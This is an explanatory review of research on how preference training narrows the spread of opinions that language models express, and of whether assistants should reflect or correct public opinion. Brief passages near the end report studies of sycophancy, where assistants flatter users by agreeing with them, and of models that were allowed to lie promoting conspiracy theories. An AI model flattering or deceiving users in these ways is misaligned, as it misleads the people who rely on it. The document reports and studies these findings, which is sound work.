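PPO and similar methods maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the model's divergence from where it started. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If p₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y and p(y) is the new one, it is the average of ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) over the new model's answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible p(y) with ordinary calculus. Raising p(y) slightly changes the objective at the rate:

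r(y) − β × (ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) + 1)

where r(y) is the answer's reward. The probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase for one answer comes out of another. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability toward the answer with the higher rate would improve the total. Solving for p(y) gives:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

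The rewards come from raters' choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that:

share of raters who prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an answer in favor of a wealth tax (A) to one against it (B). The reward gap is then ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the formula for p(y) becomes:

odds of A after training = starting odds of A × 1.5^(1 ÷ β)

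The table shows how often the model gives answer A after training, if training reaches the optimum.

| Share of A before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

Only one cell reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. Xiao, Li and colleagues show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that, in general, the model matches the raters only if β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. They also point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give A every time.

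The objective narrows the range of opinions because it scores each answer separately. Answer A always scores 0.41 higher than answer B, so giving B in 40% of conversations only lowers the model's average score.

Researchers disagree about which half of the objective causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximization of average reward and argues that the KL penalty partly limits it. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, as does *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). The table suggests that each side is partly right. Moving right along a row weakens the penalty and inflates the majority's share, so the reward term causes that increase. But even at β = 1, a model that starts at 20% or 80% ends up far from 60%, and that error comes from the penalty, which keeps the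 model close to its starting point.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies*, by Rojin Ziaei, shows that a reward based on real survey responses can still narrow the range of a model's answers. Ziaei trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning to answer survey questions as a particular person would, and rewarded each answer according to how many real respondents in that person's country had given it. A model scores highest under this reward by always giving the most popular answer, and the spread of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human spread to 21%.

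Other objectives avoid this. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. In the wealth tax example, the optimum is then 60–40, whatever split the model started with. The plain version pushed a small model toward meaningless text, because meaningless strings far outnumber sensible ones. A version that applied the bonus only to plausible text brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the raters' preferences than standard training did, on the researchers' own measure. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* sets separate weights for entropy and for closeness to the starting model. Its method worked best at settings between standard training and full proportionality.

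That paper also gives a reason to exaggerate the majority view somewhat. Raters in HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, disagreed 37% of the time. If much of that disagreement came from carelessness, following the majority removes errors. But a reward model trained on pooled choices can't distinguish a careless rater from one who sincerely opposes wealth taxes, so it treats both as noise around a single ranking.

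### Raters' preference for typical text

The wealth tax example assumes that raters compare answers that take opposite sides, but they seldom do. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair usually express nearly the same values. If raters have no preference between stances, the reward gap is zero and the formula predicts that the model's split between them won't change.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it changes anyway, because raters like familiar, predictable text. They write the reward as:

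r(y) = quality of the answer + α × ln p₀(y)

where α is the strength of the preference for text that a base model finds probable. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, and tested whether the more probable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

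With this reward, the formula for the optimum makes p(y) proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α ÷ β among equally good answers. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, which turns a 60–40 split in the starting model into 94–6. This figure is only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token of ordinary answers, in which a political stance would be a small part of what raters saw. The mechanism inflates the majority already in the model from the training text and the fine-tuning examples, so developers would not prevent it by recruiting a politically balanced panel of raters if conservatives and liberals both prefer typical text.

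### How much of the spread each stage removes

Supervised fine-tuning uses no ratings, so neither mechanism applies to it directly. Yet it caused the largest loss of spread in Ziaei's main experiment, which followed Llama 3.1 70B through its conversion into Tülu 3. Ziaei described real respondents to the World Values Survey in profiles of about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and asked each version of the model to answer six questions as those people. Ziaei measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the real answers, within each country and question. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's.

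| Version | Spread, all 12 countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, further trained on survey answers | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Fine-tuning halved the spread of the model's answers, while the share that exactly matched the respondent's own rose by only about one percentage point. Some of the lost spread was noise, since the base model's answers varied more than people's and were further from the right answer on average. But the distribution of the base model's answers was closer to the public's than that of any other model in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

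Even a perfect predictor would score below 1 here, because Ziaei recorded only each model's single most likely answer to each profile, and real people with identical profiles disagree. With one answer per profile, a perfect predictor would keep only about 31% of the human spread on average. The model trained further on survey answers stayed well above that benchmark in the Western countries. In Nigeria it kept only 11% of the human spread, where a perfect predictor would have kept 31%. It was also below the benchmarks for Ethiopia and Kenya. Thin coverage of these countries in the training text is a plausible cause, but Ziaei didn't measure it, and the smaller Qwen models in the study showed little or no gap between Western and other countries.

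The extra training on survey answers used DPO, with data much like the wealth tax example. Each pair ranked a respondent's own answer above a different answer that someone else gave to the same question. If 60% of similar people answer A and 40% answer B, then A is the preferred answer in 60% of these pairs. Ziaei set β to 0.05. At that value, the optimum for a model that starts out evenly split between A and B is to answer A 99.97% of the time. Training may have stopped well short of that, but it pushed the model in that direction.

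Supervised fine-tuning on survey answers reduced the spread much less, from 0.73 to 0.68 in the small Qwen model. The loss that language models normally use is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, so fine-tuning on varied answers should preserve variety. Ziaei suggests that fine-tuning on survey answers converges on the average answer, but that happens with a different loss function, squared error. The narrowing in Tülu 3 therefore probably came from what its example answers contained.

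A comparison of two versions of Olmo 3 7B supports this. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version, whose fine-tuning examples came from just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and little afterwards. The Instruct version, which learned from a broader mix of sources, lost 38% at fine-tuning and another 23% at DPO. Both ended up with a little over a third of the original diversity. Versions that skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's output. The rewards in that case were mostly for mathematics, code and following instructions, so they did little to make the model's answers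 on contested topics more alike.

The Think version's loss was even larger, at 78%, on prompts from PRISM, the collection from which Bhatia and colleagues drew their political questions. The loss is hard for users to notice because vocabulary stays as varied as before or becomes more so, and someone who asks twice gets different sentences with much the same content. Answers with similar content can still take different stances. The Think version's answers to PRISM prompts often contradicted each other, though Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether that reflected several viewpoints or incoherence. The Instruct version's answers contradicted each other less, which suggests that its stances had narrowed too.

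In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used a simpler test without opinions. They told models to choose between options at random in stated proportions, such as 70–30, and measured the total variation distance between the choices and the target. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same developer as Olmo 3, this distance rose with each stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44.

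Two further checks tie the error to post-training. Continuing to pre-train a Qwen model on trillions of tokens, mostly code, left its error about the same, while post-training raised it from 0.20 to 0.54. The researchers also took the difference in weights between a base model and its post-trained version and added different proportions of it to the base model. The error grew with the proportion added, and at 125% it was higher than in the post-trained version.

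### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore it

Users can't in practice restore the range of opinions by raising the sampling temperature. In the wealth tax example, if an even starting split and β = 0.1 have produced a 98–2 model, a temperature of 10 would restore the 60–40 split. But OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, and the setting applies to every token, so the rest of the reply would turn to gibberish long before the stance became balanced. Jang and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70–30 split.

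Changing the temperature within the usual range has very little effect on survey answers. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in the version of Tülu 3 trained on survey answers, 3.7% of the answers changed and the spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

Raising the temperature helps more with long texts, where small differences accumulate. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, counted how many passages of human-written fan fiction had a close counterpart in a post-trained model's output. Across five models, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased the average share from 40% to 53%. A second set of human passages of the same size contained close counterparts for 89%. The models fell furthest behind on the most unusual passages, which suggests that a higher temperature mostly adds variations on common themes. If the same is true of political essays, it would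 produce more versions of the standard arguments and few minority positions.

### Imitating a public and estimating its opinions

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two tasks that researchers often treat as one. In imitation, which they call emulation, a model answers many times as an individual respondent, and its answers form a distribution. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the results of a Pew survey on economic issues (lower is better). An even split among the options scores 0.271.

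| Model | Imitation: base | Imitation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made imitation much worse in all three pairs, though even the base models imitated the public only about as well as an even split would. Post-training improved estimation somewhat in the two larger pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the lowest estimation error, 0.142.

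GPT-4o can describe a range of answers more accurately than it can produce one. When Jang and colleagues told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 trials, but it stated the distribution correctly when asked to describe it. They then had it answer 100 Pew questions as 100 different Americans. The combined answers were a distance of 0.46 from the survey results, compared with 0.22 when they asked for the percentages in a single request. When they asked the same imaginary person the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

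*Verbalized Sampling* attributes the narrow range to a heavily post-trained model's tendency to give its single most probable reply. If the prompt asks for an opinion, that reply is one opinion, and repeating the request yields the same one. If the prompt instead asks for a percentage for each opinion, the most probable reply is the model's best guess at the whole distribution, so the tendency doesn't harm the estimate.

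The estimates can also be too wide. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for a distribution of answers for each profile and drew from it at random, the spread rose from 0.61 to 1.34. The excess was largest on a question about the importance of family, on which people nearly all agree. The answers as a whole came slightly closer to the public's, but the share that matched the individual respondent fell by 12 points. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied output than the people they are supposed to resemble.

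Understating how much opinions vary within groups also distorts the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people, then measured how far apart each pair of groups was. The differences were about 70% of their real size in base models and about twice their real size in post-trained models, which were also less accurate about which groups resembled each other.

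When a model exaggerates the majority opinion in each group, it narrows the range of answers within groups and can also push the groups apart. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a difference of 20 points. A model that always gives a group's majority answer makes the difference 100 points. If support is instead 90% and 60%, both majorities support the policy, so the real difference of 30 points disappears.

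Differences between countries can shrink in the same way. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six chat models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models became better at predicting individual respondents, but their answers for people from different countries became nearly the same. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, people from different countries scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and all the fine-tuned ones below 11. The human figure includes disagreements that have nothing to do with nationality, so a model that captured every national difference might still score below 37.9. But this doesn't explain why fine-tuning lowered the models' scores. The fine-tuned models also chose the most common human answer more often than people did.

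### Less randomness, one character or different content

Most of these results would follow if post-training simply made models less random, by making the most likely answer even more likely. That would explain why answers vary less, why moderate temperatures don't restore the variety, why models stereotype groups, and why their estimates remain good.

Besides making a model more deterministic, post-training can change which answer is most probable. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested base and post-trained models on psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability each model gave to each person's actual response, for instance in deciding whether a string of letters is an English word. The base model did better in almost every comparison. Greater determinism alone would lower a model's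 score, because it leaves too little probability for other answers. But it wouldn't change how often the model's most probable answer matched people's responses, and after post-training that answer matched less often.

The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. Researchers conventionally call anything around 0.2 small. The effect has grown over successive Qwen generations, from 0.02 to 0.16. Few of the experiments resemble opinion polls, so although the finding shows that content can change, it doesn't measure how much political content has changed. The effect isn't inevitable, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from such experiments, predicted people better after the fine-tuning, even on new tasks.

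Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest a different explanation, building on Marks and colleagues' idea that post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can write. A base model continuing an interview with a Republican draws on the way Republicans write. A post-trained model might instead write as the Assistant playing a Republican, so every respondent it plays would share the Assistant's habits and its simplified idea of the group. This would also explain the good estimates, since a helpful assistant asked for percentages will try to get them right.

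The idea is plausible, but the measurements so far can be explained without it. Lower randomness would also produce exaggerated portrayals of groups and accurate estimates, and it fits better with failures that involve no group or opinion. For example, GPT-4o answered "heads" to 85% of requests for a coin flip and chose 42 in 78% of requests for a random number from 1 to 100. Grief-Albert and colleagues accept that their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. They propose testing whether models use the same internal representations for different simulated respondents.

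Whatever its cause, the narrowing appears when models judge the kind of moral dilemmas people seek advice on. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and compared the replies with repeated judgments from ten chat models. The models matched people well where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" judgments was off by 34 points on average, so a dilemma that split people 50–50 would typically split a model's judgments about 84–16 in one direction or the other. Pooling the judgments of several models reduced the error only to about 30 points.

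The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The ten values that models cited most, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations. People's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs, although nine of the ten were the same. Models would produce this pattern if they exaggerated the most common reasons. Russo and colleagues didn't test base models, so they can't tell how much of the pattern comes from post-training. But the right prompt can recover much of the missing range. Telling the models to weigh values drawn at random, in the proportions that people use for each topic, improved their match with human judgments by 64%.

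Lower randomness therefore probably explains most of the lost spread, along with some change in content. Teaching an assistant more about the public would not be enough to make it reflect public opinion, because current models already estimate opinions much better than they imitate them. The developer would have to change the training objective, or have the assistant estimate the percentages and then use ordinary software to pick an answer at random in those proportions. Otherwise an assistant might correctly estimate that two in five Americans put a strong economy above a good democracy, and still give almost every American who asks the same answer.

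## The case for and against reflecting public opinion

Post-training narrows a model's answers, but a developer could still make an assistant reflect public opinion, for instance by having software pick answers at random in proportion to how many people hold each view. This is much easier to defend when the user wants a description of a population than when the assistant is speaking in its own voice. Someone who asks what Canadians think about euthanasia, or asks the assistant to play 500 Canadian voters, wants a description. Someone who asks whether euthanasia should be legal gets an answer in the assistant's own voice.

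### What the policy requires

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call the policy distributional pluralism. A model has this property with respect to a group if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the group is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

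Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group. The left side is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the right side is the share of the group that gives it.

The definition applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover how a model's answers to different questions combine. Suppose 70% of a public wants lower taxes and 70% wants more public spending. The share that wants both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, but a model that draws the two answers independently will endorse both in 49% of conversations. A developer could avoid this mismatch by picking one real survey respondent at the start of each conversation and having the assistant answer as that person throughout.

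Matching the opinions of the whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these percentages still gets the overall 50% right but is off by 60 points on each group.

All the applications Sorensen and colleagues list for distributional pluralism involve modeling a population, such as simulating a society or trying out a survey. They are more hesitant about applying it to a general assistant. They ask whose opinions ChatGPT should match, and note that many open-ended questions have no survey results to match.

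### Fairness, and majorities that are wrong

The fairness argument for reflection is that preference training usually fits a model to the average rater and treats disagreement as noise. People with minority opinions may therefore never hear them from an assistant that everyone around them uses. With reflection, each opinion's share of the output would depend on how many people hold it, rather than on how much they write online or whether they rated answers for a developer.

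But treating people equally doesn't require repeating all their opinions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the example of hostility toward Roma, which most people share in some parts of Europe. The paper criticizes Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. Delphi gave the most common judgment, but a system that expressed opinions in proportion to how many people hold them wouldn't be much better. If 60% of a region's people were hostile to Roma, it would express hostility in 60% of the conversations where the subject came up, including conversations with Roma users.

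Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers and matching public opinion only among those. This would deal with the worst cases, but it would make the policy partly an override. In the Roma example, the developer would remove the answers of 60% of the public and rescale the remaining 40% to fill the whole output. Somebody would have to decide which opinions to remove, because the survey doesn't show which ones are reasonable.

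A view isn't right just because most people hold it, even where no opinion is cruel. A defender of reflection can accept this and say that the assistant only describes what people think. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, defends the system this way, noting that the social scientists who run the World Values Survey don't endorse the answers they publish. This is a good defense of a report that "60% of people think this is acceptable", but a weak one of an assistant that just says "this is acceptable", because the user can't tell that the sentence is a description. The paper also concedes that people might treat such a system as a moral authority. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Robert Post compares decisions by AI to the verdicts of jurors who repeat what the public thinks when their duty is to judge for themselves.

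Santurkar and colleagues, whose measure of representativeness many later studies adopted, warned developers against optimizing it. They describe their survey questions as a probe for finding groups that a model represents badly, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They were concerned about people's prejudices, but near-random answers can also score well on this measure, which is a practical reason not to optimize it.

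### A check on developers

Probably the best argument for having an assistant reflect public opinion in its own voice is that this limits the power of a few companies. If their employees decide what an assistant says about abortion, they could influence a very large number of people. Outsiders would also have no agreed standard for objecting, whereas a published survey provides one. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that aligning AI with the public's will can help humanity stay in control of its future.

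Reflecting public opinion only weakly limits the developer's influence over a model's views. The developer still chooses the population, the survey, the date and which opinions count as reasonable, and each choice can change the result. The public also has no say in how the developer uses its survey answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* calls the practice of deriving moral rules from existing judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without letting anyone take part or argue back.

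The public can also control an assistant without having it copy their opinions. *Chain of Alignment* proposes asking people what outcomes a model's behavior should bring about or avoid, then using the best available expertise to write rules that serve those goals. People consulted this way might well decide that assistants should stay neutral on abortion, and an assistant that followed their decision would be under public control without repeating anyone's survey answer. The worry about corporate power is therefore a reason to consult the public about policy, and it supports reflecting public opinion only if the public asks for that.

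### Whether reflection prevents uniformity

If everyone consults the same assistant and it always gives the same opinion, the public may drift toward that opinion. Reflecting the split in public opinion could prevent this. Suppose 70% of people support a policy and, in each round of conversations, a random 10% of users adopt whatever opinion they hear. If the assistant always gives the majority opinion, support rises to 73% after one round and to about 90% after ten. If it gives the two opinions in proportion to their current support, support stays at 70% on average.

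Total support stays at 70%, but some users switch sides. In the first round, 2.1% of all users go from supporting the policy to opposing it and another 2.1% go the other way, purely because of which answer the software drew for them. An assistant that gave no opinion would also leave support at 70%, without these random switches. So the calculation is a good argument against giving everyone the same opinion, but it doesn't favor reflection over neutrality.

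Sorensen and colleagues also appeal to research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on one algorithm. The usual worry is that an applicant rejected by one employer's software will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive. Neither side's case transfers easily to opinions, because hearing the same view as everyone else doesn't keep anyone from getting a job. A closer parallel comes from *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a theoretical study which suggests that a shared writing assistant can make each author easier to understand while reducing the variety of language across authors.

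### One user, one answer

Reflection produces variety across many conversations, but a user usually has only one. Suppose 70% of a country's people think adult children have a duty to care for an aging parent at home, and 30% disagree. A brother and sister who are deciding what to do about their mother each ask the assistant. The chance that two draws agree, a quantity that *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses to test a model's consistency, is:

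p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The siblings therefore have a 42% chance of receiving opposite advice from the same product, and neither would see any sign that it could have advised the opposite. Asking again doesn't reliably reveal this, since a user who asks three times still has a 37% chance of getting the same advice each time.

The same example shows what reflection does for people in the minority. The table compares an assistant that reflects the split in opinion with one that always gives the majority opinion, assuming users hold the two views in the same 70–30 proportion.

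| Chance that users hear their own view | Reflection | Always the majority opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the 70% majority | 70% | 100% |
| Users in the 30% minority | 30% | 0% |
| All users | 58% | 70% |

Reflection makes the two groups' chances of hearing their own view less unequal, but fewer users overall hear the view they hold. The minority may not gain much, either. Somebody who wants advice about a parent probably needs help thinking about that parent, and a 30% chance that the model will agree with them doesn't provide that help.

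In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) apply the objection to a model that tells one user in ten that the Earth is flat. They add that the problem remains even if every opinion is legitimate, because each user hears only one and doesn't learn that the others exist. They would rather have the model describe the division of opinion in a single answer. The brother and sister would then get the same information, but the assistant would be reporting public opinion rather than voicing it.

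A defender could reply that human advice is random too, since a person who asks a random neighbor also has a 30% chance of getting the minority view. But a neighbor usually has reasons for the view and will give the same answer next week. The assistant would pick a view at random and then give reasons for it, and it could argue just as fluently for the other side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* describes arbitrary judgments of this kind as "extremely undesirable". Picking one view per user and keeping it would stop the assistant from contradicting itself to the same person, but the siblings could still get opposite advice.

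Agreeing with each user would remove the mismatch in the table, but it would be worse than the mismatch. If 70% of users say they believe in the duty and the assistant agrees with everyone, its answers split 70–30 overall, matching the public exactly. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that assistants trained on human feedback already tend toward this kind of flattery. A score that compares only overall distributions can't distinguish an assistant that flatters everyone from one that picks answers at random in the same proportions, and neither gives users a serious case for the other side.

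### Training a model to match surveys

Most of these objections are weak when a user asks for a simulation or an estimate. The user has named the population, so the developer doesn't have to choose one. A simulation is supposed to give varied answers, and an accurate estimate has to include the public's prejudices. The main concern is then whether the model describes the population correctly.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned four base models to match how groups such as Southerners or Democrats answer survey questions. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions from American surveys along with each group's answers, and they used 3,229 of the questions for training. Each example gave the model a group and a question, and the training loss was lowest when the model's probability for each answer equaled the share of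 the group that chose it. Unlike standard preference optimization, this training doesn't reward a model for giving the majority answer every time.

They tested the models on about 500 questions from polls that they had left out of the training data. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers of 22 groups (lower is better).

| Model | Best result from prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
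|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

In the smaller Llama models, prompting alone barely improved on an even split among the options, which scores 0.178. Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 40% by these averages, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 46%. The improvement was similar on questions from a different organization's survey, and it extended to groups not in the training data. For people aged 65 and over, whom earlier models matched poorly, the smallest model's distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115.

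This is strong evidence that survey data can teach a model about opinions on new questions, but the remaining error is considerable. Two samples of real people from the same group differ by about 0.031, a third of the best model's distance, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would only reduce Mistral 7B's distance to 0.07. They recommend the models for testing a questionnaire or deciding which groups to sample more heavily, but not as a replacement for human respondents.

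It's much less clear that such training changes what an assistant says in conversation. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a very small Llama chat model on the American public's answers. On new survey questions, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo also asked the original and fine-tuned models eight open questions 100 times each, including their views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference in the replies. The fine-tuned model did worse than the original on most of the general knowledge topics Jo reports.

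The comparison of open answers was informal, and Jo trained the model only on answer letters. Training on written answers might carry over better to conversation. But the result shows that a developer could report a large gain in representativeness while users noticed no change.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Prompting is an easier way to make a model reflect a population, and the wording makes a large difference. Wedgwood and colleagues found that questioning four models in a country's language hardly moved their answers toward that country's opinions. They also tried naming the country in three ways: telling the model that the user came from there, asking it to answer as if it came from there, and asking how someone from there would answer. The table shows how far each prompt moved the answers toward the country's survey results, from an average starting distance of between 0.31 and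 0.37.

| Model | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. Mentioning the user's country had little effect except on Gemini, though it is the closest of the three prompt types to ordinary use, such as when a person from Egypt asks for the assistant's own view. Gemini's figures are less reliable than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

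The gains look small partly because the researchers compared a single answer to each prompt with the whole country's distribution of answers. If 70% of a country says yes, the best possible single answer is still 0.30 away from the survey result. The study shows whether a prompt moves a model toward a country's typical answer, but not whether the model can reproduce the country's disagreements.

Prompts helped most with religion, where differences between countries are large and well known, and least with trust in institutions and democracy. Asking Qwen to predict American, British or Canadian answers moved its responses slightly further from the real ones. The models' default answers may already be fairly close to opinion in those countries, so that prompts tend to overcorrect. These weaknesses are a serious limitation for anyone who wants to simulate an election, where institutions and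 democracy are often the subject and the differences between voters are subtle.

### Opinions that have changed

Public opinion keeps changing after a model is trained, but the model's training text stays fixed until the developer updates it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested how well four recent models follow such changes. The researchers asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer to ten World Values Survey questions, in 40 countries and at several dates between about 1999 and 2023. They then placed the real and estimated answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map of national values.

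When the prompt named only the country, the models' answers came fairly close to that country's latest survey. Their average error was between 0.15 and 0.24, while a typical country is 0.40 from the center of the map. But an older survey often matched a model's answer best. The best match predated the latest survey by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude Opus 4.8.

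These lags could be too high or too low. Each country had only three or four surveys, and one picked at random would be about 1.2 surveys behind the latest on average. Claude's answers were 0.97 surveys behind, so some of its lag may be due to imprecision rather than an outdated picture of opinion. But the latest surveys date from 2017 to 2023, and opinion may have changed since.

The evidence that models understate change is clearer. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate captured between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of the real change. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. If support for a policy had risen from 40% to 60%, a model that captured half of the change would put support at 50% and describe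 a country with a clear majority as evenly divided.

Training on newer data might help, but surveys are expensive and fewer people now respond to them. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) instead used advertising data, training models to predict which groups would engage with about 1.5 million ads on Facebook and Meta's other services. American regions that responded similarly to ads also tended to have similar opinions (a correlation of 0.87), and the correlation was 0.65 for groups defined by age and sex. The trained models matched survey answers better than their base and chat versions did. Advertising data is easy to refresh, but it partly reflects whom advertisers chose to target, and the paper's correction for group size doesn't remove that effect.

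If pollsters have asked a question recently, an assistant with web access can look up the result and tell the user who was surveyed and when, so the user can allow for a small sample or an old poll. If the assistant draws on the same poll but answers in its own voice, the user doesn't see who was surveyed or when.

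## The case for and against correcting inherited opinions

An assistant that reflects public opinion also repeats the public's mistakes, such as a false belief that a vaccine causes infertility. Overriding the inherited opinion avoids this, but the developer then has to justify the replacement answer, and a justification that works for a question about vaccines may not work for one about taxes.

### What can justify an override

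The clearest reason to correct an inherited opinion is that it is factually wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could both raise and lower belief in the theories, and the true side had no consistent advantage. But the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to give only accurate information. So developers need to do something to give the truth an advantage. This reason justifies correcting only the false claim, though. Someone who believes that a government staged an attack may also have good reasons to distrust that government, and refuting the theory doesn't entitle the assistant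 to argue for trust.

Expert consensus also justifies correcting opinions when most users can't check the evidence themselves. A developer may train an assistant to follow climate scientists on the causes of warming even where much of the public disagrees. Their consensus doesn't cover how much people today should give up for people in 2100, because climate scientists have no special expertise in fairness between generations. Many economic questions have no expert consensus. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a higher minimum wage. On a market-oriented view, employers will hire less because labor costs more, while on an interventionist view, employment will hold up because demand rises or workers find jobs that suit them better. An assistant can report the studies, but presenting either prediction as the expert view would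 mislead users.

A developer can also override an opinion to protect people's rights. Where most people are hostile to Roma, the assistant should still treat Roma users as equals, since equal treatment shouldn't depend on majority approval. But appeals to rights are much less decisive when both sides make them. Supporters of legal abortion cite a woman's right to control her body and opponents cite a right to life, so a developer who overrides an opinion on abortion "to protect rights" has already decided whose rights come first.

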